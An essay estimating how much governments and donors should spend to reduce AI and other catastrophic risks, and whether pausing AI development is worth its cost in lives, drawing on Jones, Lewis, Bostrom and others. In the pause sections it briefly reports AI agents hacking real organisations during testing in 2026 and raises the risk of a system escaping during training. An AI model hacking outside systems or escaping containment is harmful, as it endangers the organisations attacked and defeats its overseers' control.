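Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that the US government should spend much more on preventing nuclear wars, pandemics and AI disasters, even if future generations don't matter. They propose measures such as prototype vaccines, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, arms control, and research on AI safety and governance. The package would cost less than $400 billion over ten years, with at most about $10 billion for AI. They think it would lower the chance of a catastrophe killing at least five billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points over the decade.

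Such a catastrophe would kill at least five in every nine people, so the package would save an average of 181,500 American lives. American agencies value a life by what people will pay for small reductions in their risk of death. At $7 million a life, the bottom of the range the Department of Transportation uses, the lives saved are worth $1.27 trillion, or $646 billion when discounted at 7% a year for ten years. Americans already alive would get about 80% of the years of life saved, so their share is $517 billion. Even on cautious assumptions, the benefit to them alone justifies the package's cost.

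The weak point is the 0.1-percentage-point reduction in risk, which Shulman and Thornley support only by asking readers to imagine a large set of worlds like ours and judge whether the package would prevent a catastrophe in one out of a thousand. Most of the money would also go to pandemics, so we can infer little about AI from the total. But the AI part is easier to justify, because at the same value per life, $10 billion spent on AI safety would be worth the cost if it prevented a catastrophe in one world out of about 50,000.

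Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that people will build advanced AI anyway and asks how much they should spend to make it safer. In his baseline case, AI carries a one-time 1% risk of extinction, ten years from now. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending one year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. Counting only people now alive, he finds that they should spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which would cut the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

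The answer is so large because people value their lives so highly. After some adjustments for the ten-year wait, Jones puts the life an average American has left at about 120 times a year's GDP per person. Removing half of a 1% chance of losing it is therefore worth 0.6 of a year's GDP. Call this amount W. If T is the number of years of spending and ξ (xi) is the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would remove, some spending is worthwhile roughly when

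**ξ × T × W > 1**

The baseline gives 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. If the money were one-fifth as effective, the result would be 0.6, and the best choice would be to spend nothing.

Nobody knows how effective the money would be, so Jones ran ten million simulations with different assumptions, including extinction risks from zero to 2%. On average, the best level of spending was 8.1% of GDP a year. The best level was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%. When he allowed risks of up to 10%, the average rose to 20.7%. Gilson (2026) reports that by January 2026 Jones was recommending at least 1% of American GDP, or more than $310 billion a year, and calling the right number "way bigger than anything we're spending now". A research field can't absorb that much money quickly, so his simulations are better evidence that spending should rise than evidence for any particular level.

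Reducing extinction risk is harder to justify to donors, who could give to global health charities instead. Lewis (2018), in *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, assumed a 1% extinction risk over the century and a project that would cut it by a hundredth for $1 billion a year. With 7.6 billion people alive, each with an average of 32.5 years left, a year of the project would save about 330,000 years of life on average. Allowing for uncertainty in these numbers, he estimated a cost of between $1,500 and $26,000 per year of life, with a mean of $9,200. That compares well with extra health spending in rich countries but badly with the best global health charities.

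The result depends heavily on the assumed danger. A commenter under Lewis's post assumed a one-in-ten risk from AI within fifty years and that $1 billion would remove the same hundredth of that risk. This gave a cost of $125 per life saved, against several thousand dollars for malaria charities. Returns would also diminish. The forum post *prioritizing x risks may require caring about future people* offers a guess that removing the first percentage point of risk might cost $10 billion and be 20 times as cost-effective at saving lives as GiveWell's top charities. Removing the next point might cost over $100 billion and be less than twice as cost-effective as those charities. A donor who cares only about living people might therefore still choose malaria nets. A government compares safety research with its own roads and hospitals, which save lives at a much higher cost.

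Where spending money can make AI safer, it is far cheaper than delay. If AI would prevent every death, a year's delay would give the average person a 0.76% chance of dying before the cures arrive. At $10 million a life, that is a loss of $76,000 per person, nearly a year of American GDP per person. But how a government raises the money matters. Gilson reports that Jones has suggested a tax on GPUs, the chips that train AI, to pay for safety research. Such a tax would probably also slow AI down a little, so a government that wanted safety without delay would have to use general taxation.

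#### The paradox of doom

In *The Paradox of Doom*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) argue that recognising the risk of human extinction can weaken people's reasons to prevent it. A selfish person discounts the future by her own yearly chance of dying plus the yearly chance that humanity ends, since either would stop her enjoying it. If she also cares about her descendants, having children can offset her own death but not extinction, so in a population of constant size she discounts the future by the extinction risk alone. In both cases, a higher extinction risk makes people care less about the future that prevention would protect. Growiec and Prettner think this helps explain why humanity spends so little on reducing catastrophic risks.

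For the selfish person, a second effect usually outweighs this one. Suppose her yearly risk of dying from other causes is 2.5%, and she learns that the yearly extinction risk is 2% instead of 1%. Her life expectancy falls from about 29 more years to 22, so removing a given amount of risk is worth 22% less to her. But a programme that removes a tenth of the extinction risk now removes twice as much, and is worth about 56% more. Doubling the baseline risk in Jones's model also raises the best level of spending on reducing it, from 15.8% to 23.2% of GDP. The paradox matters most when people can do little about the danger, or when their money buys the same small reduction however great the danger is.

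### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

Bostrom proposes racing to AGI and then pausing before deployment, when he expects safety work to go fastest. The pause is easy to justify. About 15 million people would die during a three-month wait, so lowering the extinction risk by 0.2 percentage points would be enough to outweigh those deaths. If the risk were 10%, that would mean removing a fiftieth of it.

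The two halves of the slogan conflict, because a company can wait at the harbour only if its rivals are some distance behind or have agreed to wait too, and a race makes both less likely. Bostrom writes that any lead is now only a few months. He also says that the time it takes to reach AGI is hard to change, and that small changes to the later pause probably matter more. If so, people who accept his argument should work on making sure the pause happens, not on reaching AGI sooner.

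A pause before deployment may also be less safe than he assumes. When AI agents hacked real organisations in 2026, AI companies were testing them, not launching them. A very capable system can therefore do harm while researchers are still studying it, and pausing deployment would not prevent this unless they could contain the system.

### How a pause could backfire

Bostrom lists fourteen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm besides delaying the cures. The main ones are:

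- **Bad timing.** A pause that comes too early looks pointless, and people refuse to pause later, when it would have helped.
- **Displacement.** The work moves to less careful companies, less cooperative states or secret programmes. If governments exempt national security, it moves into the military.
- **Overhang.** Chips and algorithms keep improving, and when the pause ends, AI leaps ahead instead of advancing gradually.
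- **Control.** Governments build a powerful apparatus to enforce the pause, and the world becomes more totalitarian.
- **Permanence.** A short pause hardens into a ban that nobody lifts.

Supporters of a pause reply that most of these describe a failed pause. A proper one would cover chips and algorithms as well as training, and would end when most people agreed that AI was safe or that the risk was worth taking. Governments already control nuclear material and chemical weapons without global totalitarianism, and large data centres are currently no harder to control.

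This answer works well for data centres but less well for algorithms. A researcher can improve an algorithm in her head, and stopping her would take much more intrusive monitoring than counting chips. Saying that a proper pause wouldn't fail doesn't help much either, because governments can only decide whether to attempt one. But Bostrom attaches no probabilities to his list, and one could write an equally long list of ways carrying on could go wrong. He grants that a failed campaign might still do some good, for example by winning more money for safety work as a milder alternative.

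For people alive today, the most serious danger on the list is that a pause becomes permanent. If a safe launch would bring 1,400 years of life, never launching is almost as bad for them as extinction. To be worthwhile for them, a one-year pause with a 1% chance of becoming permanent would have to cut the extinction risk by about 1.7 percentage points, compared with 0.76 if there were no such chance. If a safe launch would add only 20 years to the average life, the same 1% chance would raise the required cut by only about a third of a point.

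### Who would do the pausing

A pause is least likely to become permanent when the leading company pauses on its own and uses its lead to take extra precautions. Bostrom finds this relatively attractive because it needs no regulator and ends when a rival catches up. That also means the pause can't last long unless the case for caution is clear enough to persuade the rival to stop too.

A government moratorium could last longer, but it might also continue after it had stopped being useful. Bostrom thinks that outcome is less likely if officials impose the moratorium for practical reasons than if it follows a political movement that stigmatises superintelligence. Governments could instead allow a launch once a system met safety standards, though he doubts that they could write the standards precisely enough.

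An international prohibition with effective inspections would stop countries from moving AI development into their militaries. It would also stop development everywhere, so it carries the greatest risk of becoming permanent. Without tight enforcement, the least cooperative states would continue development while the others stopped.

Bostrom also describes a more limited agreement. If American and Chinese projects were about equally advanced, both countries could suspend large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors checking that the biggest AI centres were idle. This seems the best design for people alive today because it would prevent either side from using the other's pause to get ahead. It would also have an end date, which matters a great deal to people who don't have long to live.

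### Making the wait cheaper

The break-even figure of 0.76 points is based on the assumptions that AI would prevent every death and that nothing else would prevent any. If there were other ways of saving the same people, waiting would lead to fewer deaths. Bostrom gives the example of people becoming confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years. Fifty years of safety work would then lead to fewer deaths than a ten-year wait does now.

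He also models a case where the death rate falls suddenly once AGI is available but before anyone deploys it, to the level he expects after a successful launch. This lengthens the best pause, but not dramatically if people value each year of life 3% less than the one before, as he usually assumes, partly because he expects the fastest safety gains to come soon after AGI is available. If they value it only 1.5% less, the best pause is sometimes much longer. If the death rate doubled instead, for example because AI helped people make biological weapons, the best pause would be modestly shorter.

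Critics object that he works out the consequences of such a fall without asking how likely it is. Apart from his point about slow clinical trials, he says only that medical breakthroughs before launch are more plausible if AGI takes several decades to arrive. He gives no probability, although he models the pace of safety work in great detail.

The omission matters, but perhaps less than critics think, because the missing probability would change the answer a lot only if it were high. With the real-world death rate, a 20% extinction risk today and safety work that removes a tenth of the risk each year, his basic formula gives a best wait of about 11 years. The wait would be almost 19 years if ordinary medicine were certain to halve the death rate straight away, but about 12 if there were only a one-in-five chance of that.

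A government can also try to raise that probability. The most obvious method is to slow general AI systems but not specialised medical ones. If specialised tools could prevent a third of the deaths that superintelligence would prevent, a year's delay would need to reduce the risk by only about 0.5 points. Some people who worry about superintelligence suggest keeping AI under close control, at or below the level of human experts, for about ten years and using it for medicine and safety research. This would keep some of the medical benefits, but a system as good as the best human biologists might be dangerous if misused.

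Governments could also put far more money into research on ageing. Investors spend much more on AI than the world spends on slowing ageing, so the first extra billions might achieve a lot. Sceptics answer that more funding doesn't reliably produce medical progress, and think money spent on AGI would do more for longevity. Even if they are right, research on ageing carries almost no extinction risk.

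*Cryonics* is the practice of cooling people's bodies or brains to very low temperatures after death. If it worked, people who died during a delay might still benefit from a later launch, which would also make waiting less harmful. Nobody has revived a preserved person, and only a few hundred people have chosen cryonics. Other researchers preserve brains with chemicals, but revival would then probably require a future technology that could read the brain's structure and recreate the person from it. If everyone who died were preserved and had a 10% chance of revival, the break-even figure would fall from 0.76 to about 0.68 points. For now, preservation does almost nothing to justify a delay, but it may deserve some research funding because it could help people who will die before a cure reaches them.

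### From two weeks to no end date

The pauses proposed in 2025 and 2026 differ mostly in length. At the short end, OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks in the summer. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. The Associated Press reported that after another incident in September, OpenAI stopped training its latest models again and said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

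Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) is about gaining an "extra year or two". He wants outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, companies to coordinate their pace, and countries to cooperate. Yudkowsky and Soares go much further. According to Bostrom, their proposed treaty would have no time limit and would ban advanced AI, the computing infrastructure that supports it, and research into better algorithms.

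The table shows how many percentage points each delay would have to cut from the extinction risk to leave more of today's people alive after a launch. It assumes that AI would prevent all deaths and that, without it, about half of the people now alive would die within fifty years.

| Delay to the launch | Deaths among people now alive | Cut needed if the risk today is 10% | If it is 50% | If it is 95% |
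|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 2.4 million | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Two years | 125 million | 1.4 | 0.8 | 0.08 |
| Twenty years | 1.4 billion | impossible | 10 | 1 |
| Fifty years | about 4 billion | impossible | 50 | 5 |

The company pauses may have delayed launches by less than two weeks, so they were probably worth it if they prevented even one serious escape during training. Amodei's two-year delay would need to cut the risk of catastrophe by 1.4 percentage points, about a seventh of the 10% at the low end of the range he gave in 2023. Safety researchers might well achieve that if they used the time for safety work, but probably not if the companies spent it preparing to race again.

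The treaty's value depends almost entirely on how dangerous AI is now. If we count only the lives of people alive today, a 10% risk is too low to justify even a twenty-year ban, while a 95% risk would justify one that lowered the risk by just one percentage point. Yudkowsky and Soares put the risk above 95%, so by their own estimate their proposal makes sense for people alive today.

But the ban would have to end. On Bostrom's assumptions, launching AI with a 95% risk of killing everyone still gives the average person 70 more years, compared with 40 if nobody ever launches it. That 70-year average comes entirely from a 5% chance of a very long life, and most people would surely prefer the 40 years. AI would also have to become safer during the ban, which would forbid much of the research that might make it safer. Yudkowsky and Soares appear to rely on genetically enhanced researchers to solve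 this problem. If that means editing embryos, the researchers would need about twenty years to grow up.
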